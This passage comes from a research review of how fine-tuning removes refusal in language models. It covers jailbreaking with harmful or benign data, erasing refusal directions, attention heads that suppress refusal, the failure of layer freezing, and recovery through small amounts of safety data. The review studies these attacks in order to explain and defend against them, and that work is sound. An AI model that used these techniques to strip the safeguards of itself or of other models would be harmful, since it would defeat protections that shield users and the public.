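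Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients. The gradient from one general refusal overlapped with the average gradient from 256 refusals by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different refusals push the weights in much the same directions, so training on one can have much the same effect as training on many. After models had learned a harmless task, the repair lowered their scores on it by at most 0.3 points. The repaired models therefore don't refuse everything, but these scores don't show whether they refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

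The best figures for the third rate, how fast a model learns refusal from nothing, come from *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025). They trained the Llama-2-7B base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with varying numbers of safety examples. With no safety examples, 63.3 percent of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmful. The rate was about 21 percent with 1,000 safety examples, 7 percent with 5,000 and 3.3 percent with 7,774. So a model that had never refused needed thousands of examples to reach a level that other models regained with 1 to 50.

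That gap probably overstates the support for the gate account, because Hsiung and colleagues diluted their safety examples in a much larger dataset, while the repair runs used only safety examples. A fair comparison would train a model with no earlier safety training on the same few refusals, and another experiment by Hsiung and colleagues comes close. When they added about ten safety examples to a fine-tuning set of 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate fell from 64.0 to 44.3 percent in the model with the most earlier safety training, and from 75.3 to 49.0 percent in the model with none. The safety examples therefore helped at least as much when there was no earlier training to recover. This isn't a measure of recovery, since harmful and safe examples were mixed in one run. But it suggests that earlier safety training explains only part of the speed, and that the rest comes from what pretraining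 teaches about harm and refusal.

### Steps, learning rates and judges

Counting examples instead of training steps exaggerates the difference between these rates. Guo and colleagues trained on 100 harmless examples in batches of 20 for five passes, or 25 steps, while Zhang and colleagues trained on a single refusal for ten steps. Ham and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. They found that 500 examples jailbroke a model and 100 hardly did, but training on more examples also took more steps.

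The number of weights being trained matters even more. The next table shows Guo and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on Alpaca, along with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Training | Harmful answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
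| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Training with LoRA greatly reduces the loss of refusal from 100 harmless examples but doesn't always prevent it. The version given extra safety training on 256 examples still went from 0 to 24.5 percent harmful answers with LoRA, compared with 85.7 percent after training all the weights. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, the model also lost much of its general knowledge, so part of the lost refusal may be due to general damage. The last row is better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile, because the model lost much of its refusal but only about three points on MMLU. In the version given extra safety training on 10,000 examples, LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples raised harmful answers from 0 to 31.2 percent and left MMLU unchanged.

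Guo and colleagues also compared refusal with two abilities they had trained separately, answering science questions and recalling news articles. Training all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples cut Llama's science score from 90.9 to 77.4 percent and its news score from 46.2 to 39.8. Those losses are far smaller than the loss of refusal, but the model already scored 92.6 and 44.6 before the separate training, so these weren't really new abilities. Skills learned largely in pretraining should be harder to lose than recently learned behaviors, so the comparison doesn't show whether refusal is more fragile than other recently learned behaviors.

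Learning rates also differ between studies. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at rates above $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the rate Guo and colleagues used for training all weights, and suggests a lower rate as a simple protection. *DataRx* (2026) warns that earlier studies may have underestimated the danger by using low learning rates and well-defended models. Higher rates usually gave better accuracy on the user's task, which gives people a reason to choose them. *AsFT* (2025) found that two defences that mix safety examples into the user's data worked well only within a narrow range of rates.

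The choice of judge also affects the numbers. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to grade answers to HEx-PHI and scored the untouched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 6.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues used a different classifier on the same benchmark and got 1.5 percent. A gap of that size is too small to explain a jump to 75 or 95 percent, but it could account for many of the smaller differences between defences.

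### Lost knowledge and lost access

Knowledge is hard to separate from willingness in the refusal experiments, because nobody has a list of what the model had learned. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by using made-up facts. They created 200,000 fictional people, each with a birthday, university, employer and three other attributes, and pretrained a small model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and after that about 20,000 new ones.

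Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps. To check whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half recovered to nearly 100 percent when they retrained at any point in the first 150 steps, and to 96 percent when they retrained at the end of a run planned for 62,500 steps. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model must still have stored those facts. It had lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to the task, and they named the effect spurious forgetting.

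This design is stronger than that of any of the refusal experiments, because the model could not have learned the answers from the recovery data. The result applies to refusal only by analogy, but it suggests that fine-tuning on ten refusals restores refusal by reconnecting the model to an understanding of harm that it never lost.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explained how such a loss can be both sudden and reversible. They pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, then trained it on new people whose answers resembled those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although none of it was in the new data, and then declined slowly. During the collapse, training pushed the internal representations of all the old facts in one shared direction, which favored the new answers over the old ones but kept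 the old facts distinct from one another. Subtracting this shared shift eliminated the collapse. The slow decline came from small, separate changes to individual facts that accumulated without reversing.

In these experiments, the sudden loss of refusal was easy to reverse. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which ten safety examples were enough to restore refusal after a short run and 50 were enough after a long one. But Zhang and colleagues could repair Llama-2-7B-Chat in ten passes whether they had corrupted it with 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples, so their results show no sign of slow erosion.

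### Whether models spring back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a different explanation for how quickly refusal is lost, which is that pretraining uses so much more data than safety training. They treat a language model as a file compressor. A token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and a lower loss means a smaller file. A model of limited size has to compress the pretraining and safety data together, and it does this best by favoring the larger set.

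Ji and colleagues then add a small third dataset and derive how much worse the compression of the first two becomes. The change is inversely proportional to the size of each dataset:

$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\mathcal{D}_i}) \approx \text{the same for every } i$$

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, a disturbance moves the model about 1,000 times further from the safety data than from the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this effect elasticity and compare it to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches more.

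The derivation assumes one model fitted to all three datasets at once. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and its loss excludes the pretraining data, so no term in the loss pulls the model back toward that data. The theory also seems to predict that recovery is harder than it is. A model that has returned to its pretrained behavior should resist changing again, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments a single refusal example was enough to restore refusal.

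In the first of two tests of the idea, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and the reverse. Training later versions on earlier versions' outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so it may have been lower simply because the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

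In a second, more relevant test, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Safety fell quickly and then levelled off. Models with more safe training started out safer, fell faster and ended up less safe. Saturation could explain the fast fall and the plateau, but not this reversal. Perhaps more training of either kind also teaches the model the task's format, which would help it learn the unsafe version.

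Other results don't show the same crossing. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, more safety data helped slightly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 75.3 percent of the time with no earlier safety training, 67 to 70 percent with 5,000 safety examples, and 64.0 percent with all 7,774.

The rebound grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the scores of the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same pattern appeared with more pretraining in versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Both trends fit elasticity, but another possible explanation is that larger and better-trained models learn faster from any data, including unsafe answers. The range of pretraining is also narrow, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested elasticity over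 the whole course of training.

### The curvature argument

Elasticity doesn't explain why training on mathematics or everyday instructions should affect refusal in particular. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain this from the shape of the loss. They begin with the damage done by a small weight change $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

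Here $\Delta u$ is the fall in the average log-probability of safe answers. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's predictions on safety prompts respond to a weight change in each direction. Springer and colleagues assume that the predictions respond strongly to changes in only a few directions, so only movement along those makes $\Delta u$ large.

This ought to be reassuring. If 20 directions out of 8 billion are sensitive, a random update puts about one part in 400 million of its squared length into them. But the direction of training changes as the weights move. If $g$ is the gradient of the user's task at the start and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, then after training for a time $t$ the weights have moved by

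$$-t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\, H g + \dots$$

Even if $g$ has no component along the sensitive directions, $Hg$ may have one. Movement along those directions then grows as $t^2$, and damage, which depends on the square of that movement, grows as $t^4$.

Two weights, $a$ and $b$, are enough to reproduce this if the user's loss is $a + c\,ab$, refusal depends only on $b$, and both weights start at zero. The initial gradient is $(1, 0)$, so training at first changes only $a$, which reaches about $-t$ after time $t$. The gradient on $b$ is $ca$, or about $-ct$, so $b$ rises to about $ct^2/2$. If the curvature of refusal along $b$ is $\lambda$, the damage is about $\lambda c^2 t^4/8$, so training for twice as long does 16 times the damage.

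A fourth-power curve stays almost flat at first and then climbs steeply, which could look like a sudden failure. Whether the failure comes early depends on $\lambda$ and $c$, so the law alone doesn't establish that it does. Springer and colleagues could not measure the coupling that $c$ stands for in a real model because doing so takes too much computation. They prove that damage is inevitable if the coupling exists, but the proof covers only a short initial stretch of training.

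The assumption of sharp curvature is also less secure than it looks, because sensitivity can be concentrated in a few directions and still be low. Springer and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both found that a few directions dominate $F$, but Guo and colleagues also found that safety training reduced the largest values of $F$ about a hundredfold in most layers. This reduction is another case of saturation, since they estimated $F$ from gradients on refusals that the model had already learned.

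To test the theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much the weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was higher for openly harmful data and for bad medical and financial advice than for harmless data. But it failed to pick out 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data, and with LoRA it showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Because the overlap is calculated from the weights after fine-tuning, it tests whether damage goes with movement in sensitive directions but does not test the fourth-power law.

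### Similarity between safety data and later data

Hsiung and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. They ranked safety examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them resembled those of the later training data, then trained the model to refuse using the most similar, the least similar or a random set. These are the harmfulness rates after the later training, with 5,000 safety examples in each case.

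| Model and later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, dialogue summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 7B, harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| 13B, dialogue summaries | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| 13B, harmful examples | 80.7% | 78.3% | 76.3% |

Less similar safety data usually made refusal more durable, with one exception in the table, but the effect was modest compared with how much refusal was lost overall. Part of the larger model's gap existed before any later training, when its average harmfulness rate was 16.7 percent with similar safety data and 10.3 percent with dissimilar data. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. After training on Alpaca, 55.3 percent of the smaller model's answers were harmful with no safety data, versus 32.3 percent with all 7,774 examples.

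Springer and colleagues reject data similarity as a full explanation because tasks that look alike can differ greatly in how much they weaken refusal. The two findings are compatible if similarity is one of several factors that determine how much an update affects the sensitive directions. Either way, if the durability of refusal depends on its training examples, refusal can't be quite the same mechanism in every model.

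### What remains once refusal is gone

A model can lose refusal without losing its other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to the mathematics problems they used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful answers rose from 7.6 to 93.6 percent, while accuracy on mathematics went from 84.9 to 84.7 percent.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest evidence. Hossain and colleagues could make all 21 open-weight models they tested, including base models and five versions with added defences, comply with harmful requests while losing at most a tenth of their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU. A model that began at 45 percent could therefore drop to 40.5, so the August 2026 news based on the paper, which said the models would comply without losing ability, slightly overstated the result.

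Hossain and colleagues graded answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they were, and every model reached at least 0.74 within the limit on lost ability. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one kind of training fell from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro. Such a model no longer refuses, but it may be too incompetent to help anyone do harm, so counting refusals alone would overstate the danger.

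The comparison of base and chat models tests whether safety training erased harmful abilities. If it had, the chat models should have given worse harmful answers than their base versions after the same treatment. In the Llama 3 family, the chat models scored clearly higher at 1 billion parameters and slightly higher at 3 and 8 billion. They refused about as often as the base models and wrote better answers. In the Qwen3 family, the chat models scored lower, with an average of 0.76 against 0.84 at 4 billion parameters, partly because they refused more and partly because their answers were worse.

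The Llama result is evidence against removal, but the Qwen3 result is consistent with some loss of ability. Neither result separates the effect of safety training from that of the rest of chat training. As in Ham and colleagues' tests, a high grade doesn't mean that a harmful answer is correct.

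## Evidence from inside the network: directions, layers and circuits

If ten examples, or even one, can restore refusal, jailbreaking must leave much of what produces refusal intact. To find what survives, researchers have recorded a model's internal activity before and after it stops refusing, and altered that activity to see how the answers change.

### Directions, probes and patching

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. At each layer, a token's activations form a list of several thousand numbers. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens to this list, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of processing the token on its own.

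A direction in activation space is a pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Researchers often find one by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The safety direction in Ham and colleagues' gradient score is in weight space, not activation space. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "harmful", from a weighted sum of the activations. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to test whether the output changes.

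A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Patching provides stronger evidence because it shows that activations at some point in the network affect the output, but it doesn't identify the weights that training changed.

### One direction or several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. Erasing it barely changed most measures of ability, but TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was an exception. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues erased such a direction from Gemma-2-9B, and the model's TruthfulQA score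 fell from 61.1 to 52.8.

Erasing a direction gives the model no new information, so any harmful answers that follow must draw on abilities it already had. Erasure is therefore clearer evidence that the model retained those abilities than fine-tuning on harmful data, which might supply some of the content. It provides little evidence about where refusal is stored, because weights in many layers may contribute to one direction.

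Wollschläger and colleagues also challenged the idea that there is only one. They used gradient descent to search for directions that induced refusal when added and removed it when erased, with little effect on harmless answers. They then extended the search to whole cones of directions:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ are mutually orthogonal, and every mixture $r$ should control refusal. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models tested. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

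Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. If a later layer copies whatever lies along $b_1$ into $b_2$, erasing $b_1$ also removes the signal along $b_2$. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where erasing one did not change the strength of the others at any layer, and found several. In Gemma-2-2B, erasing four or more of these together removed more refusals than erasing the original single direction.

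This rules out the simplest account, in which all refusal passes through one channel. It doesn't establish how many mechanisms the model normally uses, because an optimiser can find routes that work even if the model doesn't normally use them. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by finding input text that suppressed one of the new directions, so ordinary tokens can at least influence it. But they trained every direction towards the same target answers, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

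Some of the variety comes from differences between kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability and because the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer together. Yet adding any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all the kinds share a core, and that each also has its own features, which affect the style of the refusal.

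Refusal is also harder to control with a single direction in reasoning models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues erased refusal directions from the reasoning models they studied, the models complied with more harmful requests, but less reliably than chat models do, and lost some general ability.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, and for refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn.

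Zhao and colleagues concentrated on harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues also report that the cosine of the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions is only about 0.1 in Llama-2, which makes the directions nearly perpendicular. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families and finds that the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

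Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test to tell them apart. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

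The test shows that the directions differ, but not that the refusal direction has no effect on the model's assessment of harm. "No" is a negative word, so the refusal direction might just make it more likely. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". A reader of their online post about the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may act shallowly, by making words of refusal more likely. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) supports that reading, since its refusal direction made a Llama model refuse harmless requests.

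The separation matters because a model can still recognize harm after it stops refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions hardly changed its internal representation of harm, which fits how quickly refusal recovered in the fine-tuning experiments. They also found that harmfulness directions differ more between types of risk than refusal directions do. This could explain why Zhang and colleagues' single refusal on one topic carried over to so many others.

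In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested more strictly whether recognition survives. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in six aligned models, then applied the same probes unchanged after jailbreaking each model with 100 harmful examples. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, the scores ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts scored about 0.84, and the probes beat it in 67 of the 72 combinations.

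Little of that recognition comes from safety training, though. Base versions of three of the models separated the same prompts almost as well, scoring 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. So the fact that recognition survived the jailbreak fits the gate account, but it isn't evidence that safety training survived. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that directions taken from late in pretraining could steer the finished chat model only modestly, while directions from any later stage of training worked much better. Models seem to learn most of the distinction in pretraining, and later training connects it more strongly to behavior.

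Recognition also changed somewhat. The probes still tended to score harmful prompts above harmless ones, but all the scores had shifted. With the cut-off set on the original model, the probes classified at most 60 percent of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 cases. A refusal mechanism that depended on a fixed threshold could fail after this shift even though the model still distinguished the two kinds of prompt.

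### Where patching restores refusal, and where the damage moves

Li and colleagues had earlier identified a band of middle layers that aligned models need to distinguish malicious requests, and proposed freezing these "safety layers" during fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues tested whether finding such layers is enough to protect refusal. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B on 5 to 100 harmful examples, with three runs for each number of examples.

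They then ran the original and jailbroken models on identical text. At one layer, they replaced all the jailbroken model's activations with the original's, at every token of the prompt and the answer, and let the jailbroken model's later layers run on the result. In Llama, whose layers run from 0 to 31, replacing the activations at layer 12 restored refusal for at most 5 percent of harmful requests. Replacing them at layer 15 restored it for 77 to 91 percent, close to the original model's refusal rate of 92 to 96 percent. Using activations from a harmless prompt instead restored refusal for almost none of the requests.

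So by layer 15 the original model's activations contain enough to produce a refusal, and the jailbroken model's later layers can still turn them into one, even though fine-tuning changed those layers too.

Freezing the first 18 layers did not protect refusal. When Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 and again trained on 100 harmful examples, Llama refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests, and patching had to reach layer 27 or 28 before refusal returned. The table gives, for each of three runs, the first layer at which patching restored at least half of the refusals.

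| Layers frozen in Llama | First layer where patching worked |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, 29 or later |
| 0–27 | 30, 30 or later, later than 30 |

Some of this movement is guaranteed, because frozen layers are identical in the two versions and patching them changes nothing. But the damage moved surprisingly far, given that layers 18 to 26 could also change. In the other five models it moved less far, to between two and nine layers above the frozen part, and these models also refused almost nothing after training with frozen layers.

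A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses when the contributions from its layers add up to more than zero, and that the early layers contribute +6 and the late ones +2. An unrestricted jailbreak might change the early contribution to −7, for a total of −5. Restoring the early activations brings the total back to +8, so the damage appears to be early. If training can't change the early layers, it can lower the late contribution to −9 instead, for a total of −3. Both jailbroken models comply because their totals are below zero, even though different layers were damaged.

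Lee and colleagues also froze the exact bands of layers that Li and colleagues had published for four models. After training on harmful examples, these models refused between 0 and 19 percent of harmful requests, compared with more than 92 percent before. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere preserved refusal about as well. Li and colleagues had tested their method on ordinary instructions and on data with a hidden trigger, so the two results don't contradict each other.

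These refusal rates understate how much freezing reduced harm. Lee and colleagues counted refusals by their wording and used a separate classifier to judge whether answers were unsafe. Freezing layers in OLMo-2-13B cut the share of unsafe answers from 89–95 percent to 23–63 percent, although the model hardly ever refused in recognisable words. Across the six models, the share of answers that were neither refusals nor unsafe rose from 7 to 30 percent. In one such answer, Llama repeated a request for a data-stealing program and then called it illegal and unethical.

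The gap was widest when training changed only the top four layers. Qwen2.5-14B then refused 1 to 3 percent of harmful requests, but at most 2 percent of its answers were unsafe. When training changed only the bottom four layers, it refused 16 to 30 percent, and 60 to 74 percent of its answers were unsafe. At least in some models, changes near the output may alter the wording of a refusal without making the model produce the harmful content. But in Llama, training only the top four layers made 70 to 75 percent of answers unsafe.

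With very few harmful examples, it did matter which layers were frozen. After training on five examples, Llama refused at most 5 percent of harmful requests with nothing frozen, 91 to 96 percent with layers 0 to 17 frozen, and 16 to 24 percent with the last 18 layers frozen. The protection from freezing layers 0 to 17 still held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. A short attack therefore seems to depend on changing the layers that patching identifies, while a longer one can succeed by changing others. All of these attacks used the same source of harmful examples and the same training objective, so other attacks might change different layers.

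### Whether the training method shapes the circuit

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) varied how a model learns to refuse. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first was ordinary supervised training. The second, reasoning-augmented training, added an explanation of the safety decision before the answer. The third was preference training with ORPO, which teaches imitation and preference together.

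On a set of harmful requests, some of them disguised, Gemma gave harmful answers 31.0 percent of the time after supervised training, 7.9 percent after reasoning-augmented training and never after preference training. But the preference-trained version refused 31.6 percent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 0.8 percent for the reasoning-augmented version.

In all three model families, the refusal directions from supervised and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented training. In Llama and Qwen3, harmful and harmless prompts differed most in the middle-to-late layers after supervised or preference training, but the difference grew gradually through the network after reasoning-augmented training. The output format may explain part of this, since a model trained to reason first doesn't begin with a refusal.

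Nguyen, Dras and Naseem then used patching to find the components with the largest effects on refusal.

| Model | Supervised | Reasoning-augmented | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head, which suppresses refusal | One late MLP, which promotes it | Spread across MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Similar effects across components | Uneven, mainly late MLPs | Similar effects across components |
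| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs, which promote refusal | One late MLP, which suppresses it | Late MLPs, which promote refusal |

The base model mattered as well as the method, since MLPs dominated in Qwen3 under all three methods. The base model also affected how easily refusal could be separated from other abilities. Adding the refusal direction to the supervised Llama model cut its score on general-knowledge questions from 35.5 percent to zero at the highest strength tested, whereas Gemma's scores stayed steady.

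The circuits are less certain than the directions. All the models showed their largest patching effects in late layers, but patching the whole state close to the output almost has to change the output. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem searched for important heads and MLPs only in the five layers with the largest effects, so they would have missed any in earlier layers. They also trained with a single random seed, so we don't know how much two runs of the same method would differ. Even two tests of the same preference-trained Gemma model gave different refusal results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

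The preference data also differed from the rest, with 11,179 prompts compared with 20,000 for supervised training. Preference training still resembled supervised training, while the reasoning-augmented models differed from the others in every family. The results suggest that the training method affects how a model computes refusal, but they do not yet show that each method produces a characteristic circuit.

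### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

A model trained to reason may represent refusal throughout its reasoning and still comply at the end. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin and colleagues trained a probe to predict refusal from activations and applied it to every token of a model's reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no cliff.

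Yin and colleagues read the high plateau as an intention to refuse, but their probe can't distinguish that from recognition of harm because its training data paired every harmful request with a refusal and every harmless one with an ordinary answer. Given Zhao and colleagues' results, the plateau may show only that the model still represents the request as harmful.

The evidence from attention heads doesn't depend on that interpretation. Yin and colleagues measured how much each head raised or lowered the probe's score at the cliff, and found a small group in the deeper layers that lowered it. Switching off 3 percent of the heads, which would be about 31 of the 1,024 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, brought the share of harmful answers below 10 percent. The models could therefore refuse many more requests without learning anything new. Yin and colleagues caution that the same heads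 may serve other purposes, that models can compensate for missing components, and that switching off too many heads can make the text incoherent.

They also selected the 700 training examples in which the drop was largest. Training on these cut harmful answers from 32.0 to 5.0 percent in one model and from 31.2 to 3.0 percent in another, close to the results from the full set of about 40,000. This is more evidence that refusal is easy to restore. It doesn't necessarily show that the cliff identifies the best examples, because Zhang and colleagues also needed few examples and didn't use the cliff to choose them.

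An affirmative opening is a weaker sign of a harmful answer in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, because words such as "Okay" are a normal way to begin reasoning. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that deep layers raised such words towards the top of the predictions whether or not the final answer was harmful.

### How thin and how local the change is

The change that removes refusal can be concentrated in a few components of the weight update. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, LoRA's update to each weight matrix had at most 16 independent components. After a short attack on the attention weights, removing the two largest components brought refusal back to between 76 and 100 percent in four models. Removing two random ones never brought it above 26 percent, though random components are also smaller. How concentrated the change was depended on the training. In Llama, removing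 the two largest components restored 99 percent of the original refusal rate after three passes through the data, but 35 percent after eight. The repair failed completely when an attacker deliberately spread the change over more components.

Restoring a single direction of activity was not always enough either. In Llama, writing the original refusal direction back into the damaged layers recovered few refusals, while copying all the activations recovered most. In OLMo-2-13B, one direction extracted from the full set of copied activations could restore refusals as well as the full set. So a direction that is enough to turn refusal off may carry only part of what the model needs to restore it.

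Estimates of how local refusal is vary even more widely. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem cite studies that locate safety in about 50 attention heads, in 5 percent of neurons, and even in a single neuron that can be altered to bypass refusal. Reblitz-Richardson instead measured which components write the refusal signal. The top head supplied 11.7 percent of the total measured for heads, the top ten supplied 45 percent, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent. MLPs supplied 38 percent of the whole signal at the point of decision.

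These results are compatible because refusal need not be stored in the same place where it can be controlled. Altering one neuron or direction can block a signal that dozens of components produce. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that MLPs push towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, while some attention heads do so mainly on harmful ones. A harmless prompt can therefore produce part of the refusal signal without being refused.

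To find where refusal is stored, researchers have to compare weights. Lee and colleagues' patching compares an aligned model with a jailbroken one, so it locates the damage from an attack, which may be in different layers from the changes made by safety training. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) comes closer by ranking individual weight changes by their effect on refusal. The important changes were spread through a 1-billion-parameter model, with slightly fewer in the early layers, but were concentrated in the second quarter of the layers in an 8-billion-parameter model. A more direct test would add the weight changes from safety training to a base model a few layers at a time, to see which are enough to produce refusal.

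## Relearning experiments after unlearning and data filtering

Patching and steering can show that an aligned model is still able to write a harmful answer, but not how a model behaves after training has erased an ability, because ordinary safety training is not designed to erase abilities. Unlearning is, and some researchers have gone further by training models without the dangerous material. Training each kind of model on the missing knowledge shows how quickly it relearns that knowledge or learns it for the first time.

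Relearning experiments provide evidence about refusal by analogy. An unlearned model gives wrong or incoherent answers, while an aligned model declines, and the two kinds of training use different objectives. The analogy is still useful, because if methods designed to remove knowledge mostly leave it in place, refusal training is unlikely to have removed it by accident. Fast relearning also shows how easily researchers can mistake suppression for removal when they look only at a model's answers.

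### What a relearning test needs

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact meaning to removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the final weights should give no clue whether the training data said 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

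where $Y$ is the answer in the training data, $\theta$ the weights after training, $U$ the unlearning process and $I$ the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help to predict the other. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so researchers retrain the model and see what comes back.

Relearning speed means little without a baseline, so an ideal test would apply the same retraining to the original model, the unlearned model and a model that never had the knowledge. Because retraining may itself supply the answers, the test would also use facts that are absent from the retraining data and can't be guessed from it, but few studies meet both conditions.

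### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger met the second requirement by splitting the unlearned facts into two groups, retraining the model on one and testing it on the other. Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Three of the four datasets covered material from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers. They removed near-duplicate questions from WMDP so that retraining on one fact would not teach the model another.

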